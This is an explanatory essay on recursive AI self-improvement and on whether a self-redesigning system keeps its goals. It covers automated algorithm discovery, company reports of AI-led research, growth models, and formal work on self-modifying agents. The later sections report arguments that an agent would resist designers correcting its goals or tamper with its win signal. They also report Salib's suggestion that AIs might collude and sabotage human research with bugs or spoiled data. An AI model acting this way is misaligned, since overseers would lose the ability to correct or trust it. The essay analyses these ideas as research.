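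In October, *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 2026) lowered the bound again, to 2.37115924. Zadeh restricted the search to parameters with certain symmetries, which left only 212,820, and designed an optimizer to suit the structure of the problem. This suggests that AlphaEvolve had improved its optimizer without finding the most useful simplification.

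None of these bounds will speed up calculations on a real computer. For matrices with a million rows, the August improvement changes the leading term by only about 0.2%, and methods of this kind have other overheads that make them impractical at any realistic size. The August study is still an unusually informative test of independent invention, because it reports what the researchers' optimizer achieved before AlphaEvolve changed it.

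### A learning rule discovered by machine

*Discovering State-of-the-Art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) reports the result closest to the idea of a seed AI, though it didn't come from a language model. A machine searched for a rule of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. People had designed all the leading rules. A typical one has the agent estimate how much reward each action will bring, then makes it more likely to choose actions that turn out better than expected.

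In the new method, a second neural network, called the meta-network, takes the place of the hand-written rule:

1. An agent plays a game. At each moment it produces its chances of taking each action, along with several sets of predictions. Two of these sets have no fixed meaning at the start.
2. The meta-network reads a record of what the agent predicted, what it did and what reward it received. It then sets targets for the agent's action chances and predictions.
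3. The agent adjusts its weights to bring its outputs closer to those targets.
4. After several such adjustments, the system calculates how a small change to the meta-network would have affected the agent's later rewards, and changes the meta-network in the direction that helps.

During the search, many agents played 57 Atari video games. The search covered both what an agent should predict and how it should use its predictions to improve. The researchers fixed the rest, including the design of both networks, the principle of learning by moving towards targets, the games and the rewards. They also gave each agent two conventional predictions, of the reward it could expect from each action and of its own later actions.

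The finished rule did better on the Atari games than any rule people had designed. The search had used those same games, so that result alone isn't strong evidence. But the rule also beat the leading methods on ProcGen, a set of 16 games that the search hadn't used and that generate new levels automatically. In NetHack, a complex dungeon game, it did well enough for third place in a 2021 competition, without any special knowledge of the game. A second search, with 103 games and tasks, produced a rule that did better than the first on some further games that neither search had used.

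This result passes all four tests more clearly than the others. The researchers found that the unlabelled predictions responded to coming events, such as large rewards, in ways that the conventional predictions didn't, though nobody had told the system to predict those things. The rule also works on unfamiliar tasks, which matters more for a learning algorithm than for a sorting routine. But the researchers tried it only on games and similar simulated tasks with clear rewards, so the result doesn't show whether a search like this could find a better way to train a language model.

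The new rule is also harder to understand than Lion. Lion fits on one line, and a person can see what each part does. The new rule consists of the weights of a neural network, so its discoverers had to study it from the outside, as researchers do with language models. The machine that found the rule produced no explanation of it either.

The discovered rule is a learning algorithm, but the search that found it stayed the same. An agent that uses the new rule becomes better at games but not at finding new rules.

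### Architectures and training methods in 2026

By 2026, several groups had AI agents working on how to train other models. *Aster* (Bicker, 2026) describes an agent that needs far fewer attempts than earlier systems, which makes it practical for experiments that take hours. Bicker reports that it set a record in the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible, and that it matched the best human design for predicting brain activity with less than 1/190 of the computing. These are the developer's own claims about his company's product.

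The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built a prototype called autoresearch, in which agents run training experiments on a single graphics processor. The prototype inspired *AutoResearch-RL* (2026), a project to discover network architectures. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark that tests how well agents design algorithms for recursive self-improvement.

The main question about such work is whether the improvements hold for larger models. Agents experiment on small models because each attempt takes little compute, but a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. In the search that produced Lion, programs that did well on small test tasks often did less well on the target tasks, so the search needed further rounds of selection. A speedrun record is good evidence about models of that size, but finding out whether the improvement carries over to larger models requires training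 them.

Commercial models provide some evidence. According to Google DeepMind, the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve on one of its largest language-style networks and doubled its training speed while improving its quality. If the figure is right, the gain is much larger than the 1% for Gemini, but Klarna's network may have had more room for improvement, since Google's engineers had already worked hard on Gemini. Google DeepMind also doesn't give enough detail to tell how much of the gain came from a new method.

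There is good evidence that machines can find optimizers and learning rules that still work outside the tasks used in the search. There is much weaker evidence that the architectures and training methods language-model agents proposed in 2026 work at larger scale.

### Whether this is only search

A sceptic may accept all these results and still deny that an AI designed anything. People chose the problems, wrote the first programs and decided what would count as success. On this view, AlphaEvolve deserves no credit for designing the algorithms, because it only tried thousands of possibilities and kept the best.

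*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. If the evaluator doesn't forbid something, it will often reward a program for doing it, so experts learn from each failed run what to add. Experts therefore do some of the creative work when they write the evaluator. Davis complained that Google DeepMind hadn't published how much human time its results took, how many settings people tried, or most of the problems on which AlphaEvolve made no progress. Without that information, it's easy to give the system too much credit.

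But human designers also work by trial and error. They learn their field from other people, work on problems posed by others, and throw away most of their ideas. Strassen is said to have found his method while trying to prove that eight multiplications were necessary. Trying things until one works shouldn't disqualify an inventor, because it would disqualify nearly all human inventors.

The results depend on the quality of the attempts as well as on filtering them. FunSearch needed millions of samples to find good programs, while AlphaEvolve needs only thousands, an improvement that Davis called remarkable. As in the self-improving coding agents, the language models contribute knowledge, mostly learned from people, about which changes are likely to help. The method doesn't depend on Google's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which presents an open system of the same kind, reports matching or beating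 AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

The reply refutes the claim that search can't be design, but a difference remains in who sets the goal. Strassen could abandon his proof when he noticed something more interesting, while AlphaEvolve keeps maximising the score it was given, even if the result is uninteresting. A seed AI could start with evaluators supplied by people, and those that measure speed or cost might remain useful for a long time. But none of these systems has had to produce a test of general intelligence, which Yampolskiy considers an unsolved problem.

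### Yudkowsky's four stages

Yudkowsky's four stages of code understanding grade what a system understands about its algorithms, so designing a new algorithm can only be indirect evidence of a system's stage. AutoML-Zero and AlphaTensor are hard to place on the scale. Both produced whole algorithms, which seems to fit the third stage, but neither had a general understanding of what a program is for. AutoML-Zero made its changes at random, and AlphaTensor had learned which moves score well in one game.

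The language models in AlphaEvolve are at the second stage, because they routinely replace one method with another that serves the same purpose. The work on Gemini's training resembles the third stage, in which a system traces a simple measure of its own thinking to the algorithm responsible and then invents a replacement. Training time is such a measure, at least in a broad sense, and the models changed a routine that affected it. But people had already picked out the routine and connected it to the timer. A system firmly at the third stage would find the slow routine itself and could explain before the test why its replacement should be faster.

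The reinforcement-learning rule adds something new to the intelligence of the agents that use it, as Yudkowsky expected of inventions at the fourth and last stage. But the search that produced the rule relied only on rewards. It used no concept of what intelligence is or how the agents' parts create it, so it involved less understanding than Yudkowsky required for the second stage.

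## How far AI systems design their own successors, and whether the gains build on each other

A learning rule or a faster routine is only one part of a new AI system. Someone still has to gather data, choose an architecture, run experiments, pay for computers and decide whether the result is good enough to build on. A seed AI would have to take over most of this work, and each successor would have to be better at it than the last. Sceptics have long doubted this could happen, because most improvement in AI has come from outside the system being improved.

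### The bootstrap fallacy

Some AI researchers called unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy" because, for several decades, programs had learned for a while and then stalled. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) collects the arguments for this view. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build an artificial chimpanzee. People learn far more, but their minds don't improve without limit either. Early AI programs either learned from experience within an area their designers had fixed, or were general and "learned" only when someone reprogrammed them.

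The most theoretical argument is that a learner fast enough to be useful would be too narrow to improve without limit. Any learner needs a bias towards some conclusions over others, or it could never generalise from a few examples. A stronger bias makes learning faster but narrows what the system can learn.

Hall rejects the conclusion, with the scientific community as his counterexample. Individual scientists have limited memories, become set in their ways and die, but the community has kept learning for centuries and has replaced many of its own basic assumptions. Its members have different biases, so someone eventually finds a bias that suits the problem. If people can build an AI as capable as a research scientist, they can build a community of such AIs.

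Hall points out that a mind able to build its equal might still be unable to build anything better. He thinks unlimited improvement needs many AIs at the level of research scientists, so he expects it to come more slowly than others feared. He also expected the first human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". That forecast now looks wrong, since programming is among the things language models do best. His main argument doesn't depend on the forecast, but it supports improvement by a community that runs experiments and learns from the world, which is very different from a program improving itself in isolation.

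### Hanson, Drexler and later sceptics

The economist Robin Hanson made a related objection in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. He thought a capable mind depends mostly on a huge stock of particular knowledge and methods, which many people build up and share, so a project that kept its improvements to itself would have to outpace everyone else combined. Yudkowsky replied that the growth of human culture is a poor guide to how an AI would improve itself, because people couldn't redesign their own brains.

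Hanson's objection is mainly about whether one system would leave the rest of the world behind. A system could redesign itself successfully while its competitors kept up.

The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI development could speed up and produce new capabilities without any system examining or rewriting itself. AI research consists of many tasks, and a different AI service could perform each one. One service might design architectures and another might write training code, and each could help people improve the other. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) agrees that recursive improvement can happen across people, AI agents, evaluators and computers working together, but adds that AI doing a growing share of the work doesn't by itself show that such a process has begun.

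More recent objections point to the parts of the job that are hard to automate:

- **Ideas.** *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) expects people to remain responsible for advances that need new ideas or a fundamental redesign. It compares self-improving AI to making self-replicating life from ordinary chemistry, where seventy years of work have produced components but no organism. Hall drew the opposite lesson from biology, since living cells do copy themselves although no factory can.
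- **Data.** Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* (2026) notes that an AI may soon write all of a programmer's code but take longer to negotiate for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised.
- **Hardware.** According to an estimate that Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. An AI that thought of experiments faster would still have to wait for computers to run them on.
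- **Testing.** A researcher named Yang told Der Spiegel (2026) that people still choose which code an AI should improve, and that AI is not yet good enough at judging its own results.

These objections suggest that the slowest remaining task will limit overall progress, even after AI has made the others much faster. They do not show that a system could never do the work.

### What the companies report

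Most measurements of AI's share in AI research come from companies that sell AI. The best known is Anthropic's statement in September 2026 that Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development. CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) explains that "leading" means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, with people still supervising. Anthropic put the share below 1% in February. It used its own models to make the ratings.

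Anthropic's engineers merge about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* (2026). In a survey of 130 employees, the typical respondent estimated that they produce four times as much with AI as without it. Anthropic cautions that these figures probably overstate the gain.

In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern". The company uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported in September that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to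 about $600 in late August. The rise is good evidence that researchers find the agents useful, but the chart measures cost, so some of the rise may come from more expensive models.

The Chinese company MiniMax claims in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) that its M2.7 model handles 30% to 50% of the daily work of developing its models. The model reads logs, diagnoses faults and adjusts training settings, while researchers set the goals and decide what to do next.

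An AI can do a large share of the work on a project and speed it up only modestly. Suppose an AI instantly does half of the work, measured by the time people used to spend on it, and people do the rest at their old pace. The project then goes twice as fast. If the AI's share is 30%, the project goes about 1.4 times as fast. The gain could be larger if the AI did its part better than people did or tried things they had no time for, but these percentages don't measure that.

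### When the original researchers do the grading

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) independently tested AI agents on research that has no automatic score. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' original authors then graded the results.

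The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the graders rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders may have judged the agents harshly for taking a different approach from their own, though they knew the questions better than ordinary reviewers would.

Anthropic reported a much better result. According to Business Standard, Anthropic's agents worked on whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers made modest progress in about a week, while the agents came close to solving the problem after more than 800 hours of combined running time. People had chosen the problem, and progress on it can be scored by measuring how well the stronger model performs under the weaker one's supervision. The agents in both studies could run experiments, but Anthropic's agents could also use a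 score to see which experiments had brought them closer to an answer.

AI systems may also be getting better at choosing what to try. Cunningham and colleagues report a comparison by Anthropic in which its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

### Five levels of self-improvement

*The Last AI Built by Humans* (September 2026) proposes a scale for how much of the process an AI controls. The paper is by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions. It has not been peer reviewed, according to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* (October 2026).

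CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* describes a scale of AI self-improvement. At the lowest level, an AI only carries out improvement procedures designed by engineers. At the next, it begins to choose how to upgrade itself. Higher up, it works out what information or experience it needs and adapts to changes after deployment. At the top, it keeps refining the methods by which AI improves. The improvements must outlast a single task and pass to successors, so a chatbot that corrects one answer doesn't count.

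The paper predicts that progress will be easier in software than in robotics or scientific discovery, but gives no date for the final level. The paper's scale measures control, while Yudkowsky's four stages of code understanding measure comprehension. An AI could therefore, in principle, reach the top of the paper's scale by selection alone, without understanding the code.

### Four rounds of automated training

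Shi, He and colleagues (2026), in *A-Evolve-Training*, tested how much of one stage of model development AI agents could manage alone. The stage was post-training, the further training that adapts a finished base model to particular kinds of work. The base was a Nemotron model with 30 billion weights, and the task was a public competition in solving logic puzzles. The system worked like this:

1. **Workspace.** People prepared and checked a base model, a data pipeline and the code for training and evaluation.
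2. **Trials.** In each round, eight identical agents received copies of this workspace. One ran it unchanged, to show how much scores varied by chance, and the others each explored a different kind of change.
3. **Report.** Another agent compared the results and looked up the scores on the competition's public leaderboard.
4. **New policy.** A meta agent rewrote the instructions for the next round, following fixed rules that it couldn't edit.

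| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting workspace | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The best human entry scored 0.87, and the system ranked eighth among about 4,000 entries on 1 June 2026.

By the third round, the agents had found ways to do much better on the internal test's equation puzzles, but the leaderboard score had barely moved. When they gave those puzzles less weight in training, the internal score for them fell but the leaderboard score did not. The meta agent concluded that the internal test had become misleading, and told the next agents to look for changes that might raise the leaderboard score while lowering the internal one.

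The system detected a fault in its own evaluator and changed its strategy. It could do this only because it had a second evaluator, which people had built. Using the leaderboard to steer the search also makes the final 0.86 a less independent measure than it looks. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they ran the campaign only once, with one base model and one benchmark. They also applied the system to models with 120 billion and 550 billion weights, but had no human results for comparison.

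The design also prevents one kind of compounding. Every round starts from the same human-made workspace, and only the instructions carry over. The improved model doesn't become the starting point for the next round or join the agents doing the research. In an earlier version, specialised agents built on each other's unfinished work, but this failed because unmeasured variations accumulated along with the intended changes. Starting each round afresh made the results comparable.

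*Sage-Evolve-Preview* (November 2026) builds on its own results. Each trained model is the starting point for the next, and a memory of failed experiments keeps the system from repeating them. When progress stalls, the system can change which tests it looks at, in case the old ones no longer reveal what needs improving. Gains in the model are therefore cumulative, but this does not show whether the system also gets better at finding them.

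### A better product or a better improver

Many papers don't test that distinction. In October, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, examined 114 studies, 90 of which described their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of those, 60% tested the result on tasks not used to select it, but only 22% evaluated two or more repeat runs of the whole process.

Chen and colleagues recommend a swap test to find out whether an improver has become better at its job. Researchers give the old improver and the new one the same starting system and the same budget, then compare the successors on fresh tasks. Suppose a coding agent has rewritten itself for 50 rounds. Its latest version will probably produce a better successor than the original did, simply because it starts from a better agent. But if each version gets $1,000 to improve the original agent, and the latest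 version produces the better result, it has become better at improving agents.

Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, only four made this comparison, though 23 reported a related one. Many compared a full run in which the improver could change with one in which it stayed fixed, as the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments did. That shows whether letting the improver change helped over the whole run, but it doesn't isolate how good the later improver is.

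Even a successful swap test shows only one gain. To show that gains compound, researchers would have to repeat the test over several generations, account for all the resources used, and find that the advantage keeps growing.

### When gains accelerate

A simple model from economics shows what compounding requires. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, measured by how much it achieves with a given amount of computing, and let *E* be the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

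> growth rate of *A* = *k* × *E*<sup>*λ*</sup> × *A*<sup>−*β*</sup>

The growth rate is the proportional increase per year, and *k* is a constant. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra effort helps. If *λ* is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate, but *λ* is less than 1 if researchers get in each other's way. The exponent *β* measures how much harder improvements become as the easy ones run out.

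Now suppose AI does all the research, so that *E* is proportional to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*<sup>*λ*−*β*</sup>. It rises as the software improves only if *λ* is greater than *β*, or in other words if *λ*/*β* exceeds 1. The following table takes *λ* as 1 and assumes that the first doubling of *A* takes a year:

| Doubling of *A* | Time if *β* = 1.5 (*λ*/*β* = 0.67) | Time if *β* = 0.5 (*λ*/*β* = 2) |
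|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 17 months | 8.5 months |
| Third | 24 months | 6 months |
| Fourth | 34 months | 4.2 months |
| Fifth | 48 months | 3 months |

Software becomes 32 times as good in about 11 years in the slower case and in less than three years in the faster one. If the faster pattern continued, the time between doublings would shrink to zero after about 41 months, so some limit on computing or on the software itself would have to interrupt it.

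The slower case is still recursive, because AI does all the research and each version is a more productive researcher than the last. It is slower because the problems become more difficult at a faster rate than the researchers improve.

Bottlenecks make it less likely that *E* keeps pace with *A*. If experiments need scarce computers, research effort might grow only with the square root of *A*. The faster case would then stop accelerating, and every doubling would take 12 months.

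### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham, who works at the research organisation METR, and colleagues at several universities tried to estimate the strength of this feedback in September 2026. They ask whether it could keep speeding up AI progress without any growth in the number of researchers, the supply of computers or other outside inputs. That depends on three links:

- **From research effort to better algorithms.** When growth is steady, *λ*/*β* equals the growth rate of software quality divided by that of research effort. Both seem to have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1.
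- **From better algorithms to more capable models.** They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points.
- **From more capable models to more research effort.** This is the least certain link.

With these values, the acceleration would sustain itself only if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

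To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. There was no clear evidence then that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold increase in productivity with Mythos Preview, or about 9% a point over 16 points. At the threshold, research would have become roughly ten times as productive over the same 16 points. The engineers' estimate is probably too high, so the true figure may be below 9%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

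They acknowledge that the conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. An average over 16 points could hide a recent rise. If productivity had doubled during the last four points, for example, the current figure would be about 19% a point. The first link is uncertain too. In one estimate they list, algorithms improve tenfold each year instead of threefold. With research effort still tripling, that would lower the threshold to about 7%, and the reported 9% would be enough. But OpenAI says the share of its research computing that it uses to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months, so research effort may also have grown faster recently, which would raise the threshold again.

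An acceleration might also be temporary. If AI can improve only some of the processes in training a model, the others will eventually limit progress, as they limited AlphaEvolve's savings in Gemini's training. Progress would then slow until AI could improve those processes too.

Cunningham and colleagues think AI may accelerate first at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as optimising code or proving theorems. It could become very good at improving algorithms without becoming equally good at work that needs experience or long-term judgement. Measuring acceleration only with coding and mathematics benchmarks could therefore miss the abilities that limit further progress.

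### Automated research and self-understanding

The word "self" in "recursive self-improvement" can suggest more than these measurements support. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it only to mean that the process feeds back into itself. By that definition, a company whose AI designs its next AI takes part in self-improvement even if neither system can explain how its own weights produce an answer.

Anthropic's 26% and MiniMax's 30% to 50% are evidence about automation, and perhaps also that models understand training code, since a model needs some idea of what the code does to repair or improve it. But these figures don't measure whether the models understand their own weights. Claude could lead all of Anthropic's research and still be wrong about how it adds numbers.

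Better research decisions come closer to what a seed AI needs, because choosing an experiment well often means predicting its result. But a model could predict how AI systems respond to changes without being able to explain how any particular network works, including its own. The agents in A-Evolve-Training learned by training and testing models that extra work on equation puzzles no longer raised the leaderboard score. They didn't need to know what had changed inside the models.

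The failures don't measure self-understanding either. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested couldn't answer two research questions that people had made progress on without understanding how their own brains work. A model's correct predictions about changes to its own weights would be better evidence, but the companies' figures for AI-led research don't separate out this kind of work.

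## Whether a system that redesigns itself can keep its goals

An AI that designs its own successors could also give them different goals, on purpose or by accident. The classic argument is that a capable system would try to prevent this. That argument works best for a system whose goals are explicitly written down, which a neural network's are not.

### Why a system would protect its goals

In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system would try to preserve its goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) summarise his reasoning in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*: a system is more likely to achieve a goal if its future versions pursue it too. Suppose an AI working on curing malaria considers a rewrite that would make it care only about chess. The rewritten AI would not object to its new goal, but fewer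 people would be cured. The AI rejects the rewrite because it judges the change by its current goal.

Bostrom made a similar argument in 2012. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* lists resisting changes to one's goals among the subgoals that help with almost any final goal, along with acquiring resources and improving one's abilities. For a seed AI, improving its abilities can conflict with preserving its goals, because greater ability helps it achieve its goal only if the improved version still has that goal.

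The argument depends on the unstated premise that a system redesigning itself knows what its goal is and can write that goal into its successor.

### Three agents and a chess game

Everitt and colleagues put Omohundro's argument into mathematical form. Their agent has a utility function, which scores events from 0 to 1, and a policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. With each action, it can also choose the policy or utility function that it will have at the next step. They compare three agents that evaluate such changes differently:

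- A hedonistic agent judges the future by the utility function it will have then.
- An ignorant agent judges the future by its current utility function, but assumes that its current policy will keep choosing its actions even if it changes that policy.
- A realistic agent judges the future by its current utility function and takes into account that the new policy will choose its actions.

The realistic agent gives an action the value

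> *Q* = E[*u*<sub>now</sub>(next result) + *γ* × *V*<sub>now</sub>(new policy)]

Here E is the average over everything that might happen, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later results less weight. *V*<sub>now</sub> is the value of letting the new policy act from then on, measured by the current utility function.

In their example, an AI plays chess by typing its moves. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always gives the maximum score of 1. We can reduce this to two steps with invented numbers. In step 1, the agent either keeps its utility function, which gives 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, or replaces it. In step 2, it makes the deciding move. Careful play wins 80% of the time and a random move wins 10%. After the replacement, all moves score the same, so suppose the agent then moves at random. Counting only the result of step 2, the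 agents value their options like this:

| Agent | Keep the utility function | Replace it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.8 | 1 | Replace |
| Ignorant | 0.8 | 0.8 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.8 | 0.1 | Keep |

The ignorant agent sees no difference because it expects to play carefully in both cases. Only the realistic agent foresees that it would stop trying to win and counts this as a loss.

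Everitt and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose the best actions by the original utility function, at least in the situations the agent reaches. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as running the same policy faster. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains a related proof, but its agent changes itself only for a definite gain. The newer theorem also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

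A realistic agent would protect a bad utility function just as well as a good one. Everitt and colleagues note that it would resist designers who tried to correct a mistake in its goals. An agent meant to learn its goals gradually might modify itself to stop learning. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess agent tampering with the program that reports whether it has won, since that would leave its utility function unchanged.

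For a seed AI, there is a more basic limitation. The model assumes that the agent can find the best policy and knows what every modification will do. An agent like that has little reason to become more intelligent. A real seed AI would redesign itself because it couldn't work out the best thing to do, and for the same reason it might misjudge the redesign. (If it insisted on proof, it would also face the Löbian obstacle.)

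### Goals that nobody wrote down

In the chess example, the utility function is text that the agent can copy. The code that trains a network contains something similar, an objective function that scores the network's behaviour. But the network may learn to pursue something else that happened to go along with high scores during training.

*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) describes an experiment in which an AI learned to open locked chests in a virtual world. The objective function rewarded it only for opening chests, and each chest required a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When researchers then put the AI in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It had apparently learned to value keys for their own sake.

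If this AI trained a successor with the same objective function, the successor might learn to value something else again. Salib imagines an AI that was trained to make paper clips and came to value bending metal. It trains a stronger AI with the same objective function, but the successor discovers that casting is more efficient and comes to value casting instead. The successor makes more paper clips, so it is an improvement by the objective function but a failure by the first AI's own goals.

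The first AI could avoid this if it could find its learned goals among its weights and copy them. Nobody knows how to do this reliably, and the introspection experiments give little reason to think that a current model could do it by introspection. A seed AI built from neural networks would therefore need to understand its own workings to preserve its goals. Selecting successors by test scores can produce a more capable one without that understanding, but to preserve goals, the tests would have to distinguish a successor that values chests from one that values keys.

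*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that an AI might eventually come to understand and edit its own weights, or design a more comprehensible AI to replace itself. But it would make the changes it preferred, which might not be the ones people wanted.

### Salib's argument against building a successor

Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, concludes that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reason not to. Alignment is the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its maker intends. People worry about building an AI more capable than themselves before they have solved it, because such an AI might compete with them for resources or stop them from switching it off. Salib argues that an AI would face the same danger from its own successor. (He uses words such as "fear" as metaphors for how a goal-directed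 system would act.)

What the AI does depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and solving alignment.

| Order of abilities | What the AI does | Danger to people, by Salib's first estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement, risk, alignment | Improves at first, then pauses until it solves alignment | Moderate |
| Improvement, alignment, risk | Improves without a pause | High |
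| Risk, improvement, alignment | Waits until it solves alignment | Low |
| Risk, alignment, improvement | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Alignment first, then the others in either order | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib thinks the third order is by far the most likely, because most people can understand why a more capable AI might be dangerous, few can improve on the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, if the AIs can influence it. The orders in which alignment comes before improvement look dangerous, but they are likely only if alignment is the easier problem. In that case, people should be close to solving alignment too, since they can already improve AI.

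### Reasons it might go ahead anyway

Salib's argument assumes that the AI cares a lot about its goals. He acknowledges that it doesn't apply to a system with no model of its own goals, and that people could still use such a system to improve AI. That exception may be large, because Claude works on its successor only when people ask it to, and a model that mostly does what it is asked may have no long-term goal that the successor could threaten.

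Even an AI with strong goals might accept the risk that a successor won't share them. Suppose the AI expects to achieve 10% of what it wants by itself. A stronger successor would achieve 90% if it shared the AI's goals, and nothing otherwise. Building the successor is the better choice if the chance that it shares those goals is above 10/90, or about 11%. If the AI could achieve 60% alone, that chance would have to be above two-thirds. Salib has shown that an AI would have a reason for caution, but the strength of that reason depends on how much the AI could achieve without a successor.

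Competition makes those prospects worse. An AI that declines to improve itself may lose to one that does improve itself, and its developers may replace it anyway. Salib answers that AIs might cooperate better than people do. There may be only a few of them at first, they might show one another their code, and identical copies could guess one another's plans. He also suggests that they might sabotage human research by adding bugs or spoiling data. But sharing code proves little if an AI's goals are hidden in billions of weights, and Salib concedes that reading goals from weights may be hard. Cooperation also has to include every capable AI, because any that keep improving themselves will produce the next generation.

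An AI might also avoid most of the danger by copying itself and making only small changes. Exact copies would have the same goals, but Salib points out that they would still be rivals if each wanted to maximise the amount of metal it bends itself. He expects such self-centred goals to be common because training usually rewards an AI for what it does, not for what others do. Faster hardware is a safer improvement, though he thinks running much faster might change an AI's priorities.

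I think this objection is stronger than Salib allows. An AI that rewrites its scaffold does not change its weights, so it has less reason to worry about its learned goals. New instructions could still direct the same model towards a different task, though. The AI could also retrain a copy of itself slightly, test the copy, and discard it if its behaviour changed in the wrong way. The remaining danger is that small changes add up over many rounds or that the tests miss them.

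### Whether a superintelligence can be predictable

Some critics think it makes no sense to look for a successor that is both trustworthy and far more intelligent. Cortese (2014) argues in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion* that unpredictability is essential to superintelligence. People would build such a system to have thoughts that they can't have, so they can't expect to know those thoughts in advance. He proposes that a seed AI should instead raise human intelligence to match its own before each new round of self-improvement, so that nobody is ever superintelligent relative to anyone else.

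Cortese is right that we can't predict all of a superior mind's ideas, but we may still know what it is trying to do. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) gives the example of an AI that controls traffic to minimize accidents on a planet where people disagree about which side of the road to drive on. We can know the AI's goal without knowing whether it will send cars to the left or the right, because that depends on which side is safer.

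This shows that the two properties are compatible, but not that we could find out a successor's goal. We would need to know the whole goal, because an AI that cared only about preventing accidents might close every road. With a trained network, we also have to infer the goal from behaviour, which can be misleading. The AI with the chests behaved as its designers wanted until keys became plentiful.

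### A weak model supervising a stronger one

An AI that took Salib's advice would have to solve alignment before going further. Two Anthropic studies from 2026 tested whether AI agents can do alignment research.

The first was the experiment in which agents came close to solving the problem of weak supervision. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a model with 0.5 billion weights as the teacher and one with 4 billion as the student. The main task was to judge which of two chat answers people would prefer. The teacher's labels were often wrong, and the agents had to find a way to train the student well with those labels alone. The researchers scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

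> (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60% and the student would score 80% with correct labels, a method that gets the student to 75% recovers 0.75 of the gap.

Two researchers tuned four existing methods and recovered 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. One of the agents' simpler methods recovered 0.68 by training the student first on the half of the labels the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them.

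People chose the problem and the models, built the datasets and the scoring system, and supplied code for the existing methods. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that agents without these directions quickly settled on similar ideas and recovered almost three times as much as the researchers had, but much less than 0.97.

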